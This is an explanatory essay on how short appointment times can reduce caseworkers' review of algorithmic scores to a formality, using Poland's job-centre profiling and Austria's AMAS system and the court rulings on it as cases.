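# Short consultation times in algorithm-assisted public assessments and the risk of perfunctory human review

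## How a score and a short appointment can turn human review into a formality

Employment services, visa offices, courts and child welfare agencies use software to help officials assess people. The software uses a person's records to calculate a score, which is a number, category or colour that guides the official handling the case. This caseworker may be an adviser in a job centre, an entry clearance officer in a visa section or a call screener on a child protection hotline. The caseworker remains formally responsible for the decision and may, on paper, override the score. But caseworkers often have only minutes per person, so review may become perfunctory, meaning that they approve the result without examining the case well enough to find an error.

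In a hypothetical but ordinary appointment, a 52-year-old woman who lost a warehouse job three weeks ago has ten minutes with an adviser. Before she speaks, the adviser's screen shows a C, which means that the software puts her chance of lasting work below the agency's cut-off and that an agency-funded training course is probably not for her. The data don't show that she is halfway through a bookkeeping certificate or that two local firms are looking for bookkeepers. In those ten minutes, the adviser has to confirm her details, explain her obligations, book the next meeting and decide whether the C is right.

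The letter comes from a system that the Austrian employment service, the AMS, announced in October 2018. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* examines the system's planning documents. Job seekers went into group A if they had a better than 66% chance of at least three months' work within seven months, and into group C if they had less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work within two years. Everyone else went into group B, where the AMS meant to spend its training money because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the other two groups. The ten minutes are an assumption; the paper reports only that Austrian counselling sessions were comparatively short and workloads heavy.

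Rationing was one reason for the score, and consistency was another. The AMS wanted the highest possible objectivity, and its defenders pointed out that caseworkers' own forecasts were more pessimistic than the software's, although the researchers suggest that the caseworkers may simply have been cautious. The AMS also wanted faster counselling, but it insisted that the final decision lay with the caseworker, who would correct for whatever the software missed, such as motivation or a network of contacts. Other authorities have used the same division of labour as a defence, which depends on the quality of the human review. Palmiotto (2024) recounts in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that when campaigners challenged a British tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them.

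### From the screen to the signature

The adviser sees the letter before meeting the woman. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to give the first piece of information too much weight even when better information follows. Psychologists measure something closely related, which is how far a person moves toward advice. For example, the adviser alone might have put the woman's chances at 60%, while the software puts them at 20%. If the adviser settles on 40%, the adviser has moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the score would give a weight of 0, and copying it would give a weight of 1.

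Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a software estimate in view. The software's estimate carried nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own earlier one. An adviser who starts with C already on the screen has not first formed an independent view, as those experts had.

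*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order by having 278 people judge Amazon products, some reading an AI summary before the customer reviews and some after. Participants anchored on whichever source they read first, and only the reviews could shift a judgement already anchored on the other source. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them. Judging products is very different from assessing unemployed people, but the result is mildly encouraging for public offices, since it suggests that a caseworker who does get to the underlying file after seeing a score may still change course. The company that built the Austrian score seems to have recognised the risk of anchoring, as it called the score a "second opinion" and warned against letting it become the first.

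Reaching the file is where the minutes go. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on the time that AI saves, borrows a formula from search theory for this. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, then V minutes of looking will find it with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ).

If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds a third of the errors in two minutes, 63% in five and 80% in eight. Lijo had the checking of AI drafts in mind, and the five minutes are only an example, so these figures are not job-centre statistics. The shape of the curve matters more than the exact figures. If formalities take up eight of the adviser's ten minutes, the remaining two are enough to catch an obvious mistake but not much else.

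An adviser may also stop looking because the screen already shows an answer. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and to overlook or discount evidence against it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the adviser accepts a wrong C, or an error of omission, in which the adviser misses something the software did not flag, for example that the woman is about to lose her flat.

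Suppose the adviser does hear about the certificate. Disagreeing with the C still takes more work than agreeing, which takes one click. Under the Austrian plans, a caseworker who overruled the software should also explain the reasons to the jobseeker, in the same short session that the software was meant to speed up. In a Dutch city where caseworkers use a rule-based tool to judge welfare claims, a legal adviser from a civil society group suspected that caseworkers short of time might avoid disagreeing with the tool because they would have to write a justification for quality-control staff to check. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports the remark from a workshop. It is an informed guess, and nobody in the study watched caseworkers at work.

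The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that officials may also leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct. An override is more clearly the caseworker's own decision than an acceptance is.

Managers' patience and the number of places on courses can also limit how often caseworkers override recommendations. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models such limits as a budget of K overrides to use over T decisions. Under the best policy, a caseworker overrides only when the gain in the current case exceeds a threshold, which is the value of keeping the override for later. With two cases to go and one override left, the caseworker should use it now only if the gain exceeds the expected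 gain from the last case. So a caseworker may sensibly let a recommendation stand despite seeing that it is wrong and knowing how to improve on it. In homelessness records from St. Louis, override rates rose when housing places had recently come free and peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. That fits rationing, but the researchers had to reconstruct the default rule from past decisions, and staffing schedules could also produce the calendar pattern.

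Accepting C has been the easier course at every step. Accepting C when it is wrong is overreliance, which means following a mistaken automated recommendation. Perfunctory review is a different fault. An adviser who accepts a correct C without checking it has not over-relied on it but has still not properly reviewed it, and nobody will notice until a C is wrong.

*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on American child protection, argues that officials under time pressure default to the algorithm and verify its outputs instead of analysing cases. Its evidence is that agencies substantiated a smaller share of maltreatment reports after adopting screening algorithms, which does not show that time pressure was the cause.

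It is also unclear whether officials defer to software more than to human advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and they did not follow it more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This evidence matters, but it has two limits. The civil servants answered shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used on childcare benefits, which may have made them more wary of algorithms. The comparison also cannot detect people who defer too readily to both kinds of advice.

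It is unclear whether experience protects reviewers from automation bias. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* concludes from four decades of research that the bias affects experts as much as novices and worsens as the automation improves. In Rosbach's study, however, more experienced pathologists relied less on the software. Laboratory findings on the effect of time pressure are also mixed.

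### Time, information, authority and incentive

A longer appointment would help the adviser only if lack of time were the problem. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person who oversees software reduces risk only if that person can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has self-control and has intentions that fit the role. They do not list time, but it matters because knowledge and attention both require it. Time should be considered separately because an agency can change it independently of the other conditions, by changing the roster, and then see whether anything else changes.

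Real review of a score, on this view, needs four things.

- **Time** is the working minutes the caseworker has for the person or file.
- **Information** is whatever would reveal an error. The Austrian model had no measure of soft skills and reduced health to a yes or no, and caseworkers had no way of knowing when a prediction was wrong. An hour with the woman would have brought out the certificate. It would not have shown the adviser how the software arrived at C.
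- **Authority** is the power to make a different decision stick. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group that, according to EDPS, had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. More meetings would not have helped.
- **Incentive** is a reason to look for errors, or at least no reason to avoid finding them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income, staff could in theory override the automated debt notices, but performance targets put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy.

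Robodebt also shows why these conditions are hard to tell apart. A target for the number of decisions limits the time available for each one and also leads managers to reward speed. If officials under such a target accept nearly everything, the cause could be the lack of time or the reward for speed, so giving them more time while still rewarding speed might achieve very little.

Caseworkers can also take a score seriously and still not respond as its designers hoped. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in which employment caseworkers received predictions of how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed, with the aim of shifting effort toward people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way, so inattention does not explain the result.

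Human review can do more harm than good when reviewers lack authority. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do it.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The obvious test for perfunctory review is the override rate: of all the cases in which the caseworker could have departed from the score, the share in which they did. The rate is simple to calculate but easy to misread, as some invented numbers show.

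Suppose the software produces 1,000 scores, each either right or wrong, and 100 are wrong. A careful caseworker checks every file, corrects 80% of the errors and mistakenly changes 5% of the correct scores. The caseworker therefore overrides 125 scores, 80 rightly and 45 wrongly, and leaves 65 errors, of which 20 were missed and 45 are new. A colleague with the same skill who checks only a random tenth of the files overrides about 12 scores and leaves about 96 errors, only slightly fewer than the 100 that would remain without any review.

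So far the override rate seems to do its job, since the careless reviewer has the lower one. Two more cases spoil it.

| Reviewer | Wrong scores at the start | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every file | 100 | 125 | 65 |
| Checks a random tenth | 100 | about 12 | about 96 |
| Changes 125 scores at random, unread | 100 | 125 | about 200 |
| Checks every file of a very accurate score | 10 | 13 | 7 |

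In the last row, the caseworker catches 8 of the 10 errors but wrongly changes 5 correct scores. The override rate is almost the same as that of the colleague who skipped nine files in ten. The caseworker in the third row has exactly the same override rate as the careful caseworker but doubles the number of errors. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, describes both failings in practice, with people either accepting a system's suggestions blindly or rejecting them on principle. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) concludes that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight and that someone also has to read the cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists the error detection rate alongside override frequency.

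Calculating an error detection rate requires knowing which scores were wrong, and this is hard to establish for predictions. If the AMS refuses the woman a course and she stays unemployed, C looks correct. If an adviser overrides C and the course gets her a job, C looks wrong, although it may have been a fair forecast of what would have happened without help. A forecast can also fail without containing an error that anyone could have found. Some people with a 20% chance of work do find work, and reading their files would not have identified them in advance. A caseworker can catch only out-of-date records or facts that never reached the model, such as the certificate.

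### When quick agreement is the right call

An adviser can reasonably accept C and move on, because review also changes some correct scores to wrong ones. If the careful caseworker from the first row reviews the very accurate score, which has 10 errors in 1,000, and still wrongly changes 5% of the correct scores, the review removes 8 errors and adds about 50. For a reviewer of that quality, checking reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Below that rate, the public would be better served if the caseworker left the scores alone and spent the time talking to people.

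People do seem to weigh effort in roughly this way. In five studies reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants over-relied on AI more when a task was harder and less when a right answer paid more. A score can also help in a busy office. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomised access to algorithmic support among workers who allocate child protection investigations, and child injuries fell by 29%. But the workers in that trial got better at scrutinising the other information to which the algorithm drew their attention, rather than simply deferring to it.

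Whether quick agreement is right therefore depends on how often the score is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. According to the developer, 80–84% of the Austrian score's predictions were correct in group A and 81–91% in group C. So between 9% and 20% were wrong, well above the 6% in the example, though for the reason just given, reviewers could have caught only some of these errors.

In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds κ / (c − R), where c is the time lost to a missed error and R is the time needed to repair one that the checker finds, both in minutes. With κ at five, R at ten and c at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. For a score that is wrong 10% of the time, the recommended checking time is about twelve minutes, which is longer than the adviser's whole appointment, so on these numbers the shortage of time does harm.

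But most of the 600 minutes fall on the woman, or on whichever office hears her complaint. If the adviser counts only 60 of them, the threshold rises to 10%, and the adviser's best choice is not to check at all, even if the appointment is twice as long.

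## Poland: job centre interviews and three client profiles

Poland's job centres began to score every registered unemployed person in May 2014. Until then, staff had chosen help case by case. Just before the reform, the law classed about 90% of unemployed people as disadvantaged, so almost anyone could apply for almost any kind of help. The main limit was money, and in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on a training course, subsidised job or similar programme. The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy wanted a uniform way to choose who got help, but almost 350 local offices made those decisions, and they answered to local government.

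Under the new procedure, called profiling, software proposed one of three profiles for each person, and the profile determined which kinds of help they could apply for. The legal basis was a short regulation, Ministerstwo Pracy i Polityki Społecznej's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), which required offices to consider a person's distance from the labour market and readiness to enter or return to it. The software contained the questions and the points.

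### From 24 answers to a profile

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) later described the questionnaire in its judgment *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018). The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software answered eight of them from registration data, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. A caseworker, called a client counsellor, filled in the other sixteen during an interview. The questions sounded open and clients answered in their own words, but the caseworker had to match their replies to a closed list, usually by ticking a single answer. The question about what made it hard to find work had 22 possible answers, which did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although clients kept mentioning both.

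*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, sets out the scoring. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant poorer prospects. Someone who had not gone beyond lower-secondary school got 8 points, someone out of work for two years or more got 6, anyone aged 50 or over got 5, and every woman got 1. A woman who fitted all four descriptions had 20 points before the interview began. If she then said she had registered mainly for health insurance, she got 4 more, and if she couldn't say when she would be free to start work, she got another 8. Out of a maximum of 155, a total above 22 led to profile II and a total above 59 to profile III.

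Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the distribution across the three profiles as 2%, 65% and 33%. The ministry's first monitoring report, *Sprawozdanie z monitoringu realizacji nowelizacji ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia* (Ministerstwo Pracy i Polityki Społecznej, 2015), gives slightly different shares for the 1.55 million people who had a profile at the end of 2014.

| Profile | Points | Help the person could apply for | End of 2014 | Niklas |
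|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | Job placement; training or start-up money in justified cases | 4.3% | 2% |
| II | 23–59 | Nearly the full range, including training and subsidised work | 67.1% | 65% |
| III | 60–155 | Special programmes, outsourced services and supported work, where an office offered them | 28.5% | 33% |

Few offices offered much to people in profile III, so in practice about a third of the unemployed got almost nothing. The profile's one attraction was that people kept the free health insurance that comes with registration without having to look for work.

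The ministry had decided in advance roughly how large each group should be. Its internal papers set a target of 20%, 60% and 20%, which it later changed to 15%, 70% and 15%, and a statistician adjusted the formula to fit. The designers did not test whether the points predicted who would find a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards, with unreliable data and a misapplied psychometric model. This suggests that reviewers had plenty to correct. Their reviews are hard to assess, however, because a profile, unlike the Austrian employment forecast, had no later outcome that could show it to be wrong.

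The questionnaire also departed from the regulation it was meant to implement. A team of ministry officials and job-centre staff had a first version, with points, by January 2013, eleven months before the ministry published a draft of the regulation. The regulation listed fifteen factors and let each office decide their weight case by case, but the software gave every answer a fixed number of points. One factor, readiness to adapt to the demands of the labour market, became a list of things a client might be willing to do. The list included working without a contract, which Polish labour law forbids, and moving abroad, which no jobseeker had to accept. A client unwilling to do anything on the list got 8 points. A caseworker who weighed the fifteen factors as the regulation allowed might well have reached a different profile from the software's, and would then have had to justify the difference.

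### About five minutes each

The earliest estimate of the interview's length in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* comes from a single understaffed office, where interviews took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. National figures from the ministry's computer system put the average interview at 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. The caseworker had to fill in sixteen questions, which allows about 20 seconds per question in a 5.2-minute interview and 15 seconds in a four-minute one.

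These figures may understate how long caseworkers spoke with clients. If the system timed only the questionnaire, it would have missed any conversation before the caseworker started typing. But caseloads left little time for long conversations. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each client counsellor, and at first offices had to profile everyone already on the register as well as new arrivals. That backlog can't fully explain the short interviews, since most were still very short in 2015. Caseworkers may have become faster with practice, or they may have stopped asking some of the questions.

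The ministry also advised caseworkers to hide the questionnaire and its list of answers from clients, so that nobody could learn which answers led to which profile. This made the interview a poor way of finding mistakes. Clients who don't know that "care for a dependent person" is on the list may not think to mention a sick parent, and they can't object to a wrong tick if they can't see the screen. Some clients didn't know that anything was being decided. One man told the researchers that he had just answered the questions and didn't know which profile he was in or what the profiles were. Many interviews took place in open-plan or shared offices, where clients might keep quiet about an illness or a prison sentence.

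### What the override rate counts

A caseworker who disagreed with the proposed profile could change it, but had to type a justification. Caseworkers saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded all such changes and that the ministry could inspect them.

The usual figure for overrides comes from a letter that the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report from it that caseworkers had changed the profile in 0.58% of all profiling cases. They date the data to the first six months of profiling in one place and to its first years in another, but the statistical report they cite covers 2014, so the first six months is probably right. The ministry counted 2.24 million profilings between late May and the end of 2014. If the 0.58% refers to the same cases, caseworkers made about 13,000 changes. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022),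 a later article by the same researchers, gives a less precise but still low figure for corrections of below 4%.

The ministry's letter also reported that 49.3% of caseworkers had changed a profile at least once. So about half of them knew how to override the software and had been willing to do it, though very rarely. At a rate of 0.58%, a caseworker with the average 234 clients would change one or two of their profiles.

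In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, Niklas writes that staff made so few changes mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Niklas had worked on a 2015 study for Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, that drew on statistics from 100 job centres and on interviews with officials and unemployed people (Fundacja Panoptykon, 2016). The ranking of time above fear probably rests on the interviews. The two reasons are hard to separate, because writing a justification took time that the caseworker didn't have and also created the record that a supervisor might question.

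Differences between offices suggest that lack of time was not the only cause. The Tribunal cites Panoptykon's figures for 35 job centres in 2015. In some, caseworkers changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative. In others, they almost never did, or did so only when the client asked in writing. Offices with similar numbers of unemployed people differed considerably, though they may have had different amounts of time per client because staffing also varied. But requiring a written request is a local management decision, which longer interviews would not have changed.

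Caseworkers also had reasons not to change a profile. People in profile III might come in only twice a year, while those in profile II came as often as once a week, and one caseworker welcomed the less frequent visits because they gave her time for people she could help. Many staff believed that people in profile III had registered only for the health insurance. The reform also tied extra money for offices, which could go to staff as bonuses, to the share of clients who found work after receiving help. One manager described telling staff to choose motivated clients from profile I for training, which the law allowed in exceptional cases. This required no override, so staff could depart from the software's priorities in choosing whom to help without raising the 0.58% override rate.

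In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) uses the Polish case to argue that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. She groups the influences on caseworkers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Lack of time is one of these working conditions, but its effect in Poland is hard to isolate because the same reform introduced the score, the extra interviews, the logged justifications and the bonuses.

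### Judgement before the score

The override rate has a larger limitation because it counts only disagreement after the calculation. Caseworkers could influence the result earlier by choosing which answers to enter.

Homelessness, for example, was not on the list, so caseworkers had to record it as something that was. One told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" if the client's only problem was having no address, and a lack of job-search skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to look for a listed difficulty behind the homelessness, such as poor health or not being convinced of the need to work (8 points). Some caseworkers made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the software proposed.

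Suppose a client has 54 points with one question left, about when he can start work, and he says it depends on finding someone to look after his mother. If the caseworker ticks "immediately", he stays at 54 and gets profile II, with access to training; "I'm not able to tell" takes him to 62 and profile III. These scores leave out the coefficients that the software also applied. Neither answer counts as an override or needs a justification, so a caseworker who wanted a particular profile and had five minutes would have found it much easier to choose the answer that produced it than to override the result.

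According to Niklas, some clerks adjusted profiles to what the unemployed person expected, while others treated the computer's answer as final or used it as one part of a wider assessment. Nobody seems to know how common each practice was. The scores might help show whether caseworkers in an office were steering clients away from profile III, since there should then be unusually many totals just below 60 and unusually few just above.

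So a rate of 0.58% does not show that caseworkers left the decision to the software. It mostly shows how rarely they were willing to record a disagreement. Steering does not show that they examined the case either, because a caseworker who already thinks she knows the answer may skip the question. For example, she may infer from old refusals of job offers that a client doesn't want to work, when the reasons for refusing may have been different or may no longer apply. Such a judgement can be as perfunctory as clicking to accept. The stronger evidence of perfunctory review in Poland is the length of the interviews, because 15 or 20 seconds is usually too little time to ask an ambiguous question, hear the answer and choose among 22 options.

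### The Tribunal and the end of profiling

AlgorithmWatch, citing the government's evaluation, reports that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The Tribunal apparently cites the same survey but describes the first result more mildly. It reports that almost 45% of job centres said profiling did not help to direct assistance better, almost 35% found it useful and more than 20% couldn't say.

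The Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, challenged the system before the Tribunal in December 2016. The main complaints were that unemployed people had no proper way to appeal against a profile, and that a ministerial regulation determined which personal data the offices collected, although the constitution required a statute. The data protection inspector added that the law did not rule out profiles based on automated processing alone.

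The minister argued against appeals on the grounds that an appeal body would have to assess an unrecorded conversation and would in effect have to repeat the profiling. That may be a fair objection, but the lack of a record also meant that nobody could check afterwards whether a caseworker had asked a question or guessed the answer. Under the ministry's regulation, an office could set a new profile if the client's circumstances changed, and had to set one if the agreed plan had not led to work in time. Neither provision was much use to a client whose circumstances had not changed and whose caseworker had ticked the wrong box.

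On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal ruled unanimously that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. It upheld the complaint about personal data and gave parliament twelve months to amend the provision before it lapsed. The Supreme Audit Office had meanwhile found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. The government abolished the system in 2019. Parliament could have met the Tribunal's objection by listing the data in the statute, without changing the five-minute interview.

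## Austria: a court case about shortened consultation times

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned a score similar to the one Poland's job centres used for five years. Austrian caseworkers would have had to use the score from a few months later. The authority argued, among other things, that shortened consultations might lead caseworkers to adopt the score routinely, so that in effect the software would decide. The dispute over the ban lasted five years and led to three court rulings. The employment service had deleted the system before the first ruling.

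The system that put the 52-year-old warehouse worker in group C was called the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (labour market opportunities assistance system), or AMAS. In *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, Bachberger-Strolz traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising, the budget for training and job subsidies was not keeping pace, and people in labour market policy were debating how to target the money better.

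### Two predictions and three groups

AMAS used a short-term and a medium-term forecast to place people in groups A, B and C, for high, middle and low chances of employment. *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter from the AMS to Austria's equal treatment ombud, defines the short-term criterion as at least 90 days' work in the next 210 days and the medium-term criterion as at least 180 days' work in the next 720. Only unsubsidised work counted.

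The groups differed in how much attention people would get as well as in what the AMS would fund.

| Group | Rule | Planned contact | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term probability above 66% | Light contact in a "service zone" | No longer courses, which might prolong unemployment |
| Middle | Everyone else | Closer contact in a "counselling zone" | The full range |
| Low | Medium-term probability below 25% | A choice between the counselling zone and an outside provider with at least twice the intensity of support | Higher wage subsidies, but restrictions on the most expensive measures |

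People under 25 went into the middle group whatever their score, because Austria guaranteed them training. The funding rules were still a plan in April 2019. Accounts of the low group's treatment differ. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes less support for the low group than for the middle group. PPC Land, a trade news site that summarised the 2025 ruling, reports that people in the low group could use 90–95% of support measures but not expensive specialised training. Both accounts could be right if the excluded measures took up a large part of the budget.

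In its judgment on the ban, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed ten inputs: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health restrictions, caring duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the person's current case with the AMS. The software turned them into a probability by logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the total, z, into a probability:

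p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The AMS used young Austrian men with no more than compulsory schooling as the reference group, and at the start of a case they had a 54% chance of meeting the short-term target. In an example the developers published, being a woman had a weight of −0.14, which would lower 54% to about 50.5%. Weights could also change sign, so that after a long time out of work, women got a supplement instead of a deduction. The AMS ran 96 versions of the model, one for each combination of two predictions, four kinds of career record and twelve points in a case, from the first day to the 48th month.

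The AMS reported high accuracy partly because it had set the thresholds, 66% and 25%, to reach that accuracy. The figures also exclude the middle group and cover only the two ends of the scale, where forecasting is easiest.

### A faster consultation with more to do in it

In 2025, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, still gave speed as the tool's purpose, saying it should have made help possible much faster, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. But the AMS had promised its critics that it would question each score, discuss it with the jobseeker and correct it where necessary, which would take time.

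The Verwaltungsgerichtshof summarised an internal AMS guideline on how caseworkers were to conduct the consultation. The caseworker had to go through the jobseeker's wishes and expectations, career and reasons for being unemployed, and then discuss the jobseeker's chances. The score was to be the starting point for a joint assessment of strengths and obstacles, which the caseworker would use to plan support. If the jobseeker and caseworker expressly disagreed about the chances, the caseworker had to record this in the written agreement that closed the consultation.

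This duty applied when the jobseeker disagreed with the caseworker, whereas the Polish duty was to justify an override. Accepting a low score might therefore have meant more paperwork for the caseworker than raising it, since people are more likely to object to a poor forecast than to a good one. This could have offset some of the pressure to agree with the software. However, caseworkers who overruled the score still had to explain why to the jobseeker, and many jobseekers who disagreed may not have said so.

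The consultation was also the only way for some facts to enter the assessment. AMAS took no account of motivation, addiction, debt, housing or a person's ability to help themselves. It recorded education at only three levels, so the woman's half-finished certificate would not have registered.

The AMS explained that corrected data would enter the calculation only on the next reference date. If a record wrongly listed a health restriction, the caseworker could delete it, but the old score would stay on the screen for the rest of the appointment. To act on the correction that day, the caseworker had to override the group assignment.

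It is uncertain how long caseworkers had for all this. Secondary accounts and campaign material give figures of ten and fifteen minutes, but neither is firm enough to treat as a measurement. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's statement of the facts describes what a caseworker had to cover but gives no duration. The court's summary of the authority's argument refers to "shortened" consultation times without giving their length before or after the change. The AMS letter compares the groups' support only in relative terms.

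Either figure would be two or three times as long as the average Polish interview, so the Polish evidence on time does not apply directly to Austria. Ten minutes would still be tight, because the guideline contained about seven tasks, which leaves less than a minute and a half for each.

It is also unclear why consultations were shortened. The score may have been meant to save time, because caseworkers would no longer have to estimate each person's chances from scratch. Suppose a caseworker spends five minutes of a fifteen-minute consultation on this estimate, and the score reduces that to one. The caseworker could use the four minutes saved to check the score, unless the agency cut the appointment to eleven minutes. Alternatively, heavy caseloads may have already made consultations short, and the score would have added an explanation and a discussion to them. In the first case, the agency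 could fix the problem by giving up some of its planned savings. In the second, it would have to hire staff or see people less often.

### The ban and the first appeal

The authority issued its ban on 16 August 2020. The ban was to take effect on 1 January 2021, the day the AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then.

The authority's main ground was that no statute expressly provided for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The law governing the AMS set out its tasks in general terms, and the authority argued that this was not enough because a profile creates new information about someone.

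The second ground was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The authority accepted that the AMS's guidelines left the final decision to the caseworker. But it said the guidelines were internal instructions that did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside could enforce. In individual cases, a decision might still rest on the score alone, and short consultations were a reason to expect this.

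The argument is plausible, but it was only about what might happen. The court's summary includes no appointment times and no figures on how often caseworkers in the pilot had accepted the score. According to PPC Land, the authority also cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. Such reports can support a general worry about automation bias, but not the claim that a particular consultation length would cause it.

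The AMS appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. The court read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. The guidelines required caseworkers to discuss the score, record the jobseeker's contrary view and then decide. The court considered these guidelines binding within the AMS and saw no reason to treat the decision as fully automated.

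On shortened consultations, the court held that the authority had confused whether the processing was lawful in itself with whether the AMS was making sure that its staff used the system lawfully. Only the first question was before the court, so possible breaches by the people who used the score were irrelevant. The court added that the authority itself had accepted that the AMS had taken suitable internal precautions.

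This separation has some merit, because staff can misuse almost any decision aid, and public bodies could hardly use one if the mere possibility of misuse made it unlawful. The court also considered that the authority had based the ban itself only on the missing statute.

But the reasoning treats routine acceptance as misconduct by individual caseworkers, whereas the authority's point was about working conditions. The AMS wrote the guideline and also controlled how long appointments lasted. If an agency asks caseworkers to do seven tasks in ten minutes, some will skip those whose omission nobody would notice, and checking the score is likely to be one of them. A caseworker who skips the check breaks the guideline, but the agency could have predicted this, and only the agency could prevent it.

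The victory came too late for the AMS. The ban covered storing the data as well as using it, and Kopf told VOL.AT that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. He put the loss at almost the full value of the roughly €2.5 million project.

### The SCHUFA test

The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for a ruling by the EU Court of Justice in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to banks, which then decide whether to lend. SCHUFA could therefore argue that the banks made the decisions, much as the AMS could argue that its caseworkers did.

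The EU Court rejected this on 7 December 2023. It asked whether there was a decision, whether that decision rested solely on automated processing and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that calculating the score can itself be the decision if the bank's action draws strongly on the score. In the German case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

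The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the automated step that largely determined it would not be covered by the rules. A rejected customer would also struggle to find out why, because the credit agency would have no duty to explain its method and the bank would generally not know it.

Two weeks later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this test to AMAS. It rejected the authority's main ground and found that existing law gave the AMS a sufficient basis to use the data to assess people's chances. But it set aside the 2020 ruling because of Article 22. It held that calculating the score was already an automated decision if the score largely determined which group a person entered and this affected the person significantly, even if a caseworker had the formal right to decide last.

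The court also said that the training and guidelines on which the lower court had relied might show that the group did not depend exclusively on AMAS, but did not rule out that AMAS was decisive. The lower court had made no findings on what else caseworkers considered or how much weight they gave it. It would have to hold a hearing and examine how the AMS intended caseworkers to use the score. This mattered because the law on the AMS contained no provision allowing an automated decision of this kind.

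The comparison with the SCHUFA case is open to question. That case involved a credit agency, a bank and a customer, and the EU Court was partly concerned that dividing the process between two companies would leave a gap in the customer's legal protection. The AMS both calculated and used the score, so a jobseeker knew whom to ask. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof relied on what the cases had in common, which was that someone else formally made the decision after the software produced a score. That seems reasonable, because a score can dominate a decision just as easily when the official who sees it works for the agency that calculated it.

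The new test makes the length of a consultation much more relevant. Under the 2020 reading, any real intervention by a caseworker took the decision outside Article 22. After SCHUFA, a court must assess how strongly the caseworker's action follows the score. If caseworkers have no time to look at anything but the score, that is evidence that the score is decisive.

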